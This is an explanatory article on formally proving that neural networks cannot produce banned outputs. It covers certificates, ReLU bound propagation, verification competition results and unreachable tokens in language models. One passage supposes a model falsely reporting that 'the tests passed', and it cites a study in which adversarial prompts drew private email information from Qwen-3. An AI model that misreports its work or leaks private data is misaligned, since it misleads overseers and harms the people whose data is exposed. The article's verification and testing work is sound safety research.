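# Proofs that a model cannot produce a behavior, used as explanations

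## What it means to prove that a model cannot do something

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove what a trained neural network will or will not output on every input of a stated kind. Such a proof can show that the model cannot produce a particular output on any of those inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave an early example in *Reluplex*. They studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs an advisory such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. The team proved that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. Engineers usually read such a result as a guarantee, but one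 can also read it as the beginning of an explanation, though an odd one, because the behavior to be explained never happens.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so one can treat the trained network as an ordinary mathematical function and prove theorems about it.

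Much of the work on verification deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. Each case is linear and easy to reason about on its own, but the combinations are hard to handle because there are so many. Each unit may be in either state, so a network of 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations.

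Proving that a model cannot do something requires a property, which states which inputs are allowed and which outputs are banned. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network gives a banned output. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem as a yes-or-no question: given a network N and a condition P that describes the bad case, are there an input x and an output y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds? The query is satisfiable (SAT) if they exist, which means there is a counterexample, and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if they don't, which means the property holds.

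An outsider can check a SAT answer much more easily than an UNSAT one. SAT comes with a counterexample, so the outsider can run the network on it once and look at the output. UNSAT is a claim about every allowed input, and when the inputs are real numbers there are infinitely many, so no number of runs can confirm it.

The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this imbalance. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof lies with the tool that reports a violation, which must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that reports UNSAT doesn't have to supply a proof, and requiring one is still, in their words, a "longer term goal". A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10. The organizers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples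 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

Because computers round their arithmetic, even the single run can show a violation on one machine and not on another when the input is very close to the boundary. In 2026 the organizers therefore ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output satisfied it only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organizers would not use that counterexample to mark a rival tool's UNSAT answer as wrong.

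### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it settles every property, given enough time. (Usage varies between papers, so the definitions are worth checking each time.)

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that any search for counterexamples will never miss a true property if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, though such a method proves nothing. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, works roughly like this. It samples the inputs, estimates the range of outputs from the samples, and reports UNSAT if the banned outputs lie outside that range. Its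 developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

Many useful verifiers instead give up completeness. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method for explaining individual network outputs, describes the usual reason. The verifier computes a range that contains every possible output, but the range may be too wide to exclude the banned ones, even though the network never produces them. The verifier should then return "unknown". This is inconvenient for an engineer but does no harm to anyone who relies on the proofs the verifier does produce. Wrongly returning "true" would harm them, because an explanation of why something cannot happen is worthless if it can.

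Szász and colleagues argue that current verifiers prove facts about the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network is a program that rounds at each step and may add numbers in different orders. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1. They built networks that use such differences to behave well in exact arithmetic but badly in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested failed to detect the bad behavior. For now, then, a proof that a model cannot do something applies to the mathematical model, and extending it to the running program requires a separate argument.

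### Certificates

Even if a verifier's algorithm is sound, a bug in its code can make it return UNSAT wrongly. Computer scientists addressed this problem long before neural network verification by writing programs that produce evidence for their results. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a certificate or witness, which is an easily checked proof that the output is correct. The user then needs to trust only the checker, which is often a much simpler program.

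The first example is about coloring a graph, which is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. The problem is to decide whether every vertex can be colored red or blue so that each edge connects a red vertex to a blue one. If the answer is yes, the coloring itself is the witness. If the answer is no, the program can return a closed loop with an odd number of edges, whereas a bare "no" would leave the user wondering whether it had searched thoroughly enough.

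If a graph contains a ring of five vertices, two colors are not enough to give the ends of every edge different colors. Suppose the ring's vertices are a, b, c, d and e, in that order. If a is red, then b has to be blue, c red, d blue and e red. But the last edge joins e to a, and both are red. Starting with blue only swaps the colors. The argument works for a graph of any size, so in a graph with a thousand vertices, one such ring rules out all 2^1000 possible colorings.

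Finding the odd loop takes little extra work. The program colors one vertex, gives its neighbors the other color, and continues outward, recording where each vertex's color came from. If both ends of some edge have the same color, the program traces the colors back from each end until the two paths meet. The paths and that edge together contain an odd loop. To check the answer, a person only needs to see that this loop is in the graph, that its length is odd, and that odd loops cannot be two-colored. They don't need to know how the program found the loop or, as McConnell and colleagues stress, the harder theorem that every graph without a two-coloring contains an odd loop.

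The idea that programs should prove their answers became a design principle because of a bug that made one program wrongly report that something was impossible. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes what happened. In 1991 LEDA, a software library developed by Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, gained a program for testing whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without any edges crossing. The program supplied a drawing when the answer was yes, but no evidence when it was no. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw, along with a drawing of it. They needed some days to find the mistake, and concluded that a program should give the user a proof with each answer, simple enough to check. They then extended the test so that a "no" comes with a small pattern inside the graph that cannot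 be drawn without crossings.

Checkers can have bugs too. Alkassar and colleagues admit that a published checker for another problem, pairing up as many vertices as possible, failed to test whether its input was a valid pairing. They propose formally proving that the checker is correct, which is feasible because checkers are short.

A counterexample shows that a neural network can produce a behavior, just as a two-coloring shows that a graph can be colored with two colors. A proof that the network cannot produce the behavior corresponds to an odd loop, which shows that no two-coloring exists. In 2022, Isac and colleagues knew of no network verifier that produced such proofs, and they built a mechanism that lets a broad family of verifiers do so. These proofs may have to be enormous, whereas an odd loop is never longer than the graph.

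### "Why this output?" and "Why never that one?"

Most methods for explaining AI models start from an output the model has given, such as a loan rejection or the label "cat" on a photograph. A positive explanation tells why or how a model produces the behavior it does, while a negative explanation tells why it never produces some other behavior on any allowed input. Even a thousand correct positive explanations of individual outputs don't establish what the model will do on another input. A negative explanation, however, may not tell the reader why the model gave a particular harmless output.

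"Why never?" is a different question from "why not?", which is about a single case. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) address "why not?" in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. For one prediction on one input, they define a "Why?" explanation as a set of feature values sufficient for that prediction, and a "Why Not?" explanation as a change of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. They prove that each "Why?" explanation overlaps every "Why Not?" explanation and would stop doing so if any member were removed, and that the reverse also holds.

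A scheduling program may leave out a customer's order because including it is impossible or because it would make the schedule worse. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) presents a method for explaining such omissions to operators of imaging satellites. The method forces the order into the schedule and solves the problem again. If no schedule can include the order, the method explains why with a minimal set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied. For example, the order may need a certain pass over the target, but that pass overlaps with another one, and no alternative pass leaves a chance to send the data down. If a schedule with the order exists but is worse, the explanation lists which orders would have to be dropped and how much value the operator would lose.

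Philosophers have argued that explanations of impossibility are a distinct kind. Lange (2013), *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, gives the example of a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails every time because 23 is not divisible by three, whereas a description of her hand movements could explain only a particular failed attempt. On Lange's account, the mathematical fact explains her failure by showing that it is more necessary than any causal law could make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* likewise treats such cases as apparently non-causal. A trained network fits this pattern fairly well. Its weights could have been different, as could the number of strawberries, but once the weights are fixed, arithmetic determines what the network can output.

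Not every certificate is a good explanation. Researchers in automated planning, where programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, have had certificates of unsolvability for years, but *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls them "not very satisfying as explanations". *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) likewise describes them as better suited to automatic checking than to human understanding, and adds that explaining unsolvability remains understudied. Both works describe an alternative, which is to look for an "excuse", meaning a change to the task that would make it solvable. The odd loop is a convenient case because the same data lets a checker verify the proof and helps a reader understand it. With networks, one has to distinguish the certificate, which is the data, from the negative explanation, which is an account that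 a person could follow.

### A running example

A network with three ReLU units is enough to show most of what matters. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2)

The banned output is any y of at least 1.5. A counterexample would be a pair of allowed inputs that brings y up to 1.5 or beyond. A few runs look reassuring:

| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1) | ReLU(−x1) | ReLU(x2) | y |
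|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Four runs can't prove the property, but the network is small enough to check by hand. If x1 is positive, the first unit outputs x1 and the second outputs 0. If x1 is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x1. Either way, the two add up to the absolute value of x1, which is at most 1. The third unit never outputs less than 0, and the network subtracts its output, so it can only lower y. So y is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 at, for instance, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. This maximum is 0.5 below the start of the banned range, so the query is UNSAT. If the ban had started at 0.9, that same input would have been a counterexample.

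Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) settle a toy query in the same way in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Its output is a sum of non-negative terms, so it cannot be −1 or less. In the example here, the reason is slightly less obvious because it lies in a relation between two units. Each can output 1, but they never both do so on the same input. This relation is needed to explain why the output cannot reach 1.5.

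Nobody can prove by eye that a network with thousands of units cannot do something, so the work goes in stages. Researchers first state the banned behavior precisely, prove that it cannot occur, and let others check the proof. They then try to reduce the proof to something a person can read, and judge whether the result explains anything. The result is ready for use only after these steps. One use is in a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a stated purpose.

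## Stating the banned behavior so that it can be proved

An engineer has to make a claim like "the system never ignores an oncoming aircraft" exact before anyone can prove it. This means deciding which inputs the claim covers, which outputs it bans, how the system turns the network's numbers into an action (the decoding rule), and how much of the system the proof should cover. The engineer then negates the claim to get the query for the verifier.

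The negation is easy to get wrong. The property is that no allowed input leads to a banned output, so its negation is that at least one does. The query therefore keeps the condition on the inputs but describes the banned outputs instead of the desired ones. If an engineer mistakenly put the desired outputs into the query, UNSAT would mean that the network never behaves well on any allowed input. The annual competition uses the same convention, and Ladner and colleagues explain that each specification defines a counterexample.

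### An aircraft and a photograph

In the ACAS Xu networks, the ban on "clear of conflict" for an oncoming intruder is one of ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked. The query is whether any input meets all of these conditions:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading relative to the aircraft's is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on.
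- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.
- The score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores.

The last condition describes the banned output, and its form depends on the decoding rule. Each network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. If the condition requires the banned advisory's score to be "no higher" than the others, instead of "lower", the ban also covers ties.

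Each of the 45 networks corresponds to one previous advisory and one time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The team left out three networks, all with a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remaining, so repeating the advisory was presumably acceptable. The property held on the other 42. The proof doesn't cover the sensors that supply the five inputs, or what the aircraft does after it receives the advisory.

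*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls such properties domain-specific because they depend on what the data mean, and uses ACAS Xu as its main example. Robustness properties require less knowledge of what the data mean. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. For a photograph, δ limits how much each pixel can change. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses color images of 32 by 32 pixels and a limit of 1/255, a single step of brightness in each color channel. This limit still allows roughly 3^3072 different digital images around each photograph.

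Suppose the network labels a photograph "cat" and there are nine other possible labels. A counterexample is an image within the budget on which some other label scores at least as high as "cat". The query therefore joins nine conditions with "or". The aircraft query joined its conditions with "and" because the aircraft property bans a particular output, whereas robustness requires one. The definition does not require "cat" to be correct, and the two networks in that benchmark mislabel about 40% of unaltered test images.

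The file format used for queries also affects what a proof covers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the first version of the field's standard query language. A query could refer to only one network, so users had to merge several networks to verify them together, and the file they verified was not the one they deployed. They also could not specify whether the verifier should treat numbers as exact or rounded. The new version allows several networks, requires a number type for each input and output, and gives every query a precise mathematical meaning.

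### Why "cannot" is harder to define for language models

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so the competition's safeNLP benchmark uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. Its designers generated rewordings of a sentence, computed their embeddings, and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer at every point in the box. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that computes the embeddings.

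When the language model itself writes the answer, there is a problem with the outputs too. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T is the temperature, and higher values make the probabilities more equal. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token has a positive probability. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a decoder that samples from these probabilities may pick any token. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive. In exact arithmetic, the model can therefore produce any text.

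The engineer has to make a weaker claim, which depends on the decoder. A greedy decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, so the claim can be that a banned token is never the top choice. If the decoder samples only from the k highest-scoring tokens, the claim must be that the banned token is never among those k. If sampling is unrestricted, the claim must be that the probability is at most some number p. The choice of p should account for the number of responses, since a one-in-a-million chance per response still allows about a thousand bad responses in a billion.

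### A token that can never be the top choice

Language models do offer one kind of impossibility that a person can check by hand. Suppose a model has no bias terms, and the output vector of token D is the average of those of tokens A, B and C. The rest of the network turns the prompt into a hidden vector h. To get a token's score, the model multiplies its output vector w by h, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This operation is linear, so D's score is always the average of the other three:

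s_D = w_D·h = (w_A·h + w_B·h + w_C·h) / 3 = (s_A + s_B + s_C) / 3

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. At least one of A, B and C therefore scores as high as D, and D can share first place only if all four scores are equal. For example, let the vectors be A = (4, 1), B = (1, 4), C = (1, 1) and D = (2, 2), with no other tokens in the vocabulary and T = 1:

| h | s_A | s_B | s_C | s_D | Probability of D |
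|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.15 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The certificate is the list of weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). To check it, one confirms that the weights are nonnegative, add up to 1, and combine the vectors of A, B and C into that of D. The rest of the network doesn't need to be examined, because the argument holds for every h and hence for every prompt. It would also hold after any retraining that left these four vectors unchanged. As with the odd loop in a graph, the data that prove the claim also explain it. D cannot score higher than all of A, B and C because its vector is the average of theirs. The proof leaves ties to the decoding rule, and on a real machine rounding could decide a near-tie in D's favor.

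The same weights limit D's probability under sampling. The exponential function is convex, which means that its graph curves upward. Jensen's inequality states that for such a function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values:

exp(s_D) ≤ [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)] / 3

So the exponentials for A, B and C add up to at least 3·exp(s_D). The softmax denominator is the sum of these three terms and exp(s_D), so it is at least 4·exp(s_D), and D's probability is at most 1/4. The last row of the table reaches this limit. In a larger vocabulary, the other tokens also have some probability, so D's stays below 1/4, though it may come close. The bound holds at any temperature, because dividing all the scores by T leaves D's score the average of the other three.

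Limiting D to a probability of 1/4 at each token is too weak to count as a ban. Over ten tokens, the limit guarantees only that the probability of D appearing at least once is no higher than 1 − (3/4)^10, or about 94%, so a useful bound for whole responses requires other methods. Sampling from the top two tokens can also produce D, because D ranks second in the first row.

Bias terms, which add a fixed amount to each token's score whatever the prompt, can break the proof. If D's bias is 0.1 and the others' are 0, D alone has the highest score in the last row. The certificate still works if D's bias is no larger than the average of the other three biases.

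### Such tokens in real models

*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proved the general result for models without bias terms. The convex hull of the vocabulary's output vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If a word's vector lies inside the hull, then in every context some word on the hull has a higher probability, so the interior word's probability is always below one half.

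The researchers also trained small models with output vectors of 50 to 200 entries. In the most restricted model, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.004%, compared with 44.3% for the top 500 words outside the interior set. In a stronger model with 200 entries, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%. The number of interior words is less certain, because the researchers used an approximate detector and adjusted it until it flagged at least 1,000 words in each model.

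Two years later, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) introduced an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. It checks whether any hidden vector gives the target token a higher score than every other token. Each comparison is a linear inequality, even with bias terms, so a standard solver can decide whether all of them can hold at once. If they can't, no prompt makes the token the greedy choice. If they can, the token may still never be the greedy choice, because there may be no prompt that produces such a hidden vector. The test assumed that each entry of the hidden vector lies between −100 and 100.

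Grivas and colleagues found no token that could never rank first in the seven language models they tested, which included BERT and GPT-2. They did find such tokens in 13 of 143 translation models. Most were single characters or noisy fragments. Two were word stems, but the model could build the same words from other tokens, so a proof that a model can't produce one token doesn't rule out the word. Grivas and colleagues also left open what happens under beam search, a decoding method common in translation that keeps several candidate texts at once. A token that never ranks first might still survive in one of those candidates.

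Later work gives little reason to expect many such tokens in large models. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more models and found none. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a hidden vector with as few as two dimensions can in principle make any token the top choice. For example, if all the output vectors lie on a circle, each wins when h points in its direction. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

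Where such tokens exist, outsiders may be able to identify them from the model's outputs, without access to its weights, using a method described in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Unreachable outputs are much more common in classifiers that assign several labels at once. According to *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023), if such a classifier has fewer features than labels, exponentially many combinations of labels are impossible whatever the input. The paper treats this as a defect and constructs an output layer that keeps the meaningful combinations possible. An engineer who wanted to ban a token could do the opposite and replace its vector with an average of other tokens' vectors.

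### How a specification can fail

A verifier can give a correct proof of a useless property, most simply when the assumptions contradict each other. Isac and colleagues note that a solver may return UNSAT because the query's bounds are inconsistent. In the three-unit network from the running example, both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If an engineer added the requirement that x1 be at least 2, no inputs would be allowed, and the verifier could prove any ban, including one on outputs of 0 or more, which the original network often produces. In the aircraft property, rounding π down to 3 would have the same effect, since no heading is both at least 3.10 and at most 3.

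The solver often finds an empty proof suspiciously fast, and the same proof would hold for any network. To test for one, the engineer can remove the output condition and run the query again. The solver should now return SAT, with any allowed input as the witness. If it returns UNSAT, the input region is empty. An unsat core, which is a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory, also shows that the region is empty when the core contains only assumptions about the input.

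A region can also contain inputs but be too narrow to matter in practice. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an image classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves. One example movement is 0.00001 meters, far less than the width of a hair. Such a benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but a robot's camera will shake by more than this distance.

The aircraft property has a similar weakness. At the stated speeds, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they reach the same point on the map in less than a second. A "strong" turn is 3 degrees per second, so even the right advisory would change the aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

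Properties are harder to prove over wider regions. The team's verifier ran out of time on a property that covered almost every position and speed. An engineer can judge a region by widening it until the verifier finds a counterexample, as the team did for robustness. At one of their test points, the largest safe region size, δ, lay between 0.025 and 0.05. The engineer can then compare that size with the disturbances that occur in use, or count how many recorded inputs fall inside the region.

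Sometimes the formula describes the wrong behavior. Another of the ten aircraft properties required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but the team later judged the behavior acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory. People can tell that a property is too strict when they find its counterexamples harmless. A property that is too lax is more dangerous because the proof succeeds, and people discover the mistake only when the system does harm without violating the property.

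For some harms, nobody can yet write an adequate formula. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lumos* that the properties people want from language models often come from human ethics, which is "not inherently formal". They define a distribution of prompts, sample from it, and estimate how often the responses are acceptable. In one test they found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. An email address is easy to specify because it is an exact string, but even here the method gives a statistical estimate over the chosen distribution, whereas a proof would cover every allowed prompt.

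Deception is much harder to specify. "The tests passed" may be a lie or an accurate report, depending on what happened, so a list of banned strings can't define deception. Deceiving someone roughly means making them believe something you think is false. A formula for this would have to refer to what the model takes to be true, which researchers can't yet read reliably from its internal numbers, and to the reader's beliefs, which aren't in the network. An engineer could instead train a second model to score responses for honesty and ban the low scores. But the proof would then show only that the model can't produce a low-scoring response. The verifier couldn't detect errors in the scoring, so people would discover them only by reading responses that passed and finding lies.

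## Proving it by computing bounds layer by layer

Bound propagation is the way to prove that a network cannot give a banned output that takes the least computation. The verifier starts with the ranges of the allowed inputs and computes, layer by layer, ranges that contain every value the network can take on those inputs. If the final range contains no banned output, the network cannot give one on any allowed input.

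### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives every unit a lower and an upper limit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, set out the formulas. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds the biases b. If μ holds the midpoints of the input ranges and r holds their radii (half their widths), the output ranges have these midpoints and radii:

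μ' = Wμ + b

r' = |W|r

|W| is W with the minus signs removed, because a negative weight flips a range without making it narrower. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the verifier only has to apply the ReLU to both ends of the range:

[l, u] → [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2), and y must stay below 1.5. The inputs to the three units are x1, −x1 and x2, and each ranges from −1 to 1. After the ReLUs, each range is 0 to 1, with midpoint 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output layer has weights 1, 1 and −1, so the midpoint of y is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its radius is 1.5. This bounds y between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove that y stays below 1.5.

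An output of 2 would require x1 to be both 1 and −1. Intervals can't rule this out because they record only the range of each value, not how the values depend on each other.

Computing a separate range for each of a classifier's scores can also lose the relation between them. Suppose label A scores h + 1 and label B scores h, where h is between 0 and 10. Their ranges, 1 to 11 and 0 to 10, overlap even though A always scores exactly 1 higher. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the property into the last layer and computing the range of the difference directly. This doesn't recover relations lost in earlier layers.

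### Lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation preserves some of these relations by placing a straight line above each unit's output and another below it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is:

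ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at height 0 for z = l and height u for z = u. The graph curves upward, so it never rises above the line in between. For the lower line, any slope α from 0 to 1 will do:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz

If the range of z doesn't cross zero, the unit is always active or always inactive, and no approximation is necessary.

In the running example, l = −1 and u = 1 for all three units. The first unit is therefore at most (x1 + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x1)/2. Their sum is:

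(x1 + 1)/2 + (1 − x1)/2 = 1

The third unit enters with a minus sign, so it needs a lower line, and α = 0 gives ReLU(x2) ≥ 0. Therefore y ≤ 1, which proves the property. The proof works because both upper lines are still written in terms of x1, so x1 can cancel.

In general the lines give y ≤ 1 − αx2, which has a maximum of 1 + α at x2 = −1, so the proof succeeds only if α is below 0.5. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. Here that means α = 0.5 and a bound of exactly 1.5, so the proof just fails. Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement and could certify robustness to input changes up to 26% larger.

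In a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output. It replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with a line, using the upper line where the unit raises the output and the lower line where it reduces it. It then writes the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. To maximize the resulting linear formula, it sets each input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient to the bottom. The lines require the bounds l and u for every unit, which the verifier gets by treating that unit as the output.

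### The certificate and how to recheck it

The certificate for the running example fits in a table:

| Unit | Range of its input | Line | Largest contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | −1 to 1 | upper | (x1 + 1)/2 |
| ReLU(−x1) | −1 to 1 | upper | (1 − x1)/2 |
| −ReLU(x2) | −1 to 1 | lower, slope 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 |

In general, the certificate contains the range for every unit, the slopes of the lower lines, and, if the verifier considered separate cases, multipliers explained below. The checker confirms that every slope is between 0 and 1 and that no multiplier is negative. It then recomputes the ranges from the weights layer by layer, makes one pass back from the output to the inputs, and compares the result with the banned range.

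Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that any valid setting of the slopes and multipliers gives a sound bound. A bad choice only weakens the bound, so a bug in the search for slopes can make a proof fail but can't make a false proof pass the check. The checker must still round safely, for example by rounding every upper limit up, or use exact fractions.

A certificate that is easy to check may still be hard to read. If the verifier chooses separate slopes for each unit's range, the number of slopes can grow with the square of the number of units. Nobody could follow a list that long the way they can follow the table above.

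### Better slopes and separate cases

Since every allowed slope gives a true bound, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best one. *Fast and Complete* (2020) does this with gradient steps, small repeated adjustments like those used to train networks. The technique is now called α-CROWN. In the running example, the bound is 1 + α, so the steps lower α to 0.

Sometimes no choice of slopes gives a tight enough bound. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) for inputs between −1 and 1, and the banned behavior is any y of at least 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the network never produces the behavior. But each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. They add up to x1 + 2, which can be as large as 3, so the proof fails. Only upper lines appear in this bound, so there is no α to adjust.

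The verifier can then use branch-and-bound. It picks a unit whose input may be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, because in each case the unit is exactly linear. It splits again wherever the bound is still too weak. Here three cases are enough:

- If x1 + x2 < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 2.
- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then y = 2x1, which is at most 2.
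- If x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0, then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

Splitting only the first unit would have left a bound of 3, at x1 = x2 = 1. With enough splits, branch-and-bound proves or disproves any property of a ReLU network, but each split can double the number of cases. The record of the cases is a proof tree, which needs its own method of checking.

Ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of the condition that defines a case. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit of the running example and considers the case x1 ≥ 0. The second unit's input, −x1, can't be positive in this case, but a calculation over the original range still lets it reach 1. The method in *Beta-CROWN* adds the condition to the formula with a multiplier β of at least 0. Because x1 isn't negative here, adding βx1 can't make the formula smaller:

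−x1 ≤ −x1 + βx1 = (β − 1)x1

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the second unit is inactive throughout the case, while β = 0 gives a limit of 1 again, which is correct but not useful. Gradient steps can find good values of both α and β, and graphics processors can work on many cases at once. On a common set of image problems, Wang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch-and-bound with conventional linear programming solvers.

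### What current verifiers can prove

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines these techniques. The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, while the 2026 results cover 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the 2026 main track, 1,982 of them with an UNSAT answer. Its results on five benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

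| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries | UNSAT | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Proofs about the aircraft networks have become much faster. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 limit was 116 seconds per query, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many queries.

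A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have only two or three layers, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than a ReLU network. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any of their properties. The CIFAR-100 figures understate what the tools can do, because the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

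ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, returned UNSAT on all 200 queries in the transformer benchmark, 77 more than the winner. This result needs caution because the designers had removed nearly all queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. Elsewhere in the main track, the organizers recorded ten wrong results or missing counterexamples for ACT.

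The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 queries, and the organizers recorded no errors. It uses much the same combination of bounds and splitting as the winner. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. As more people write verifiers with coding agents, certificates become more valuable, because perhaps nobody has read the code closely.

### What bounds cannot do

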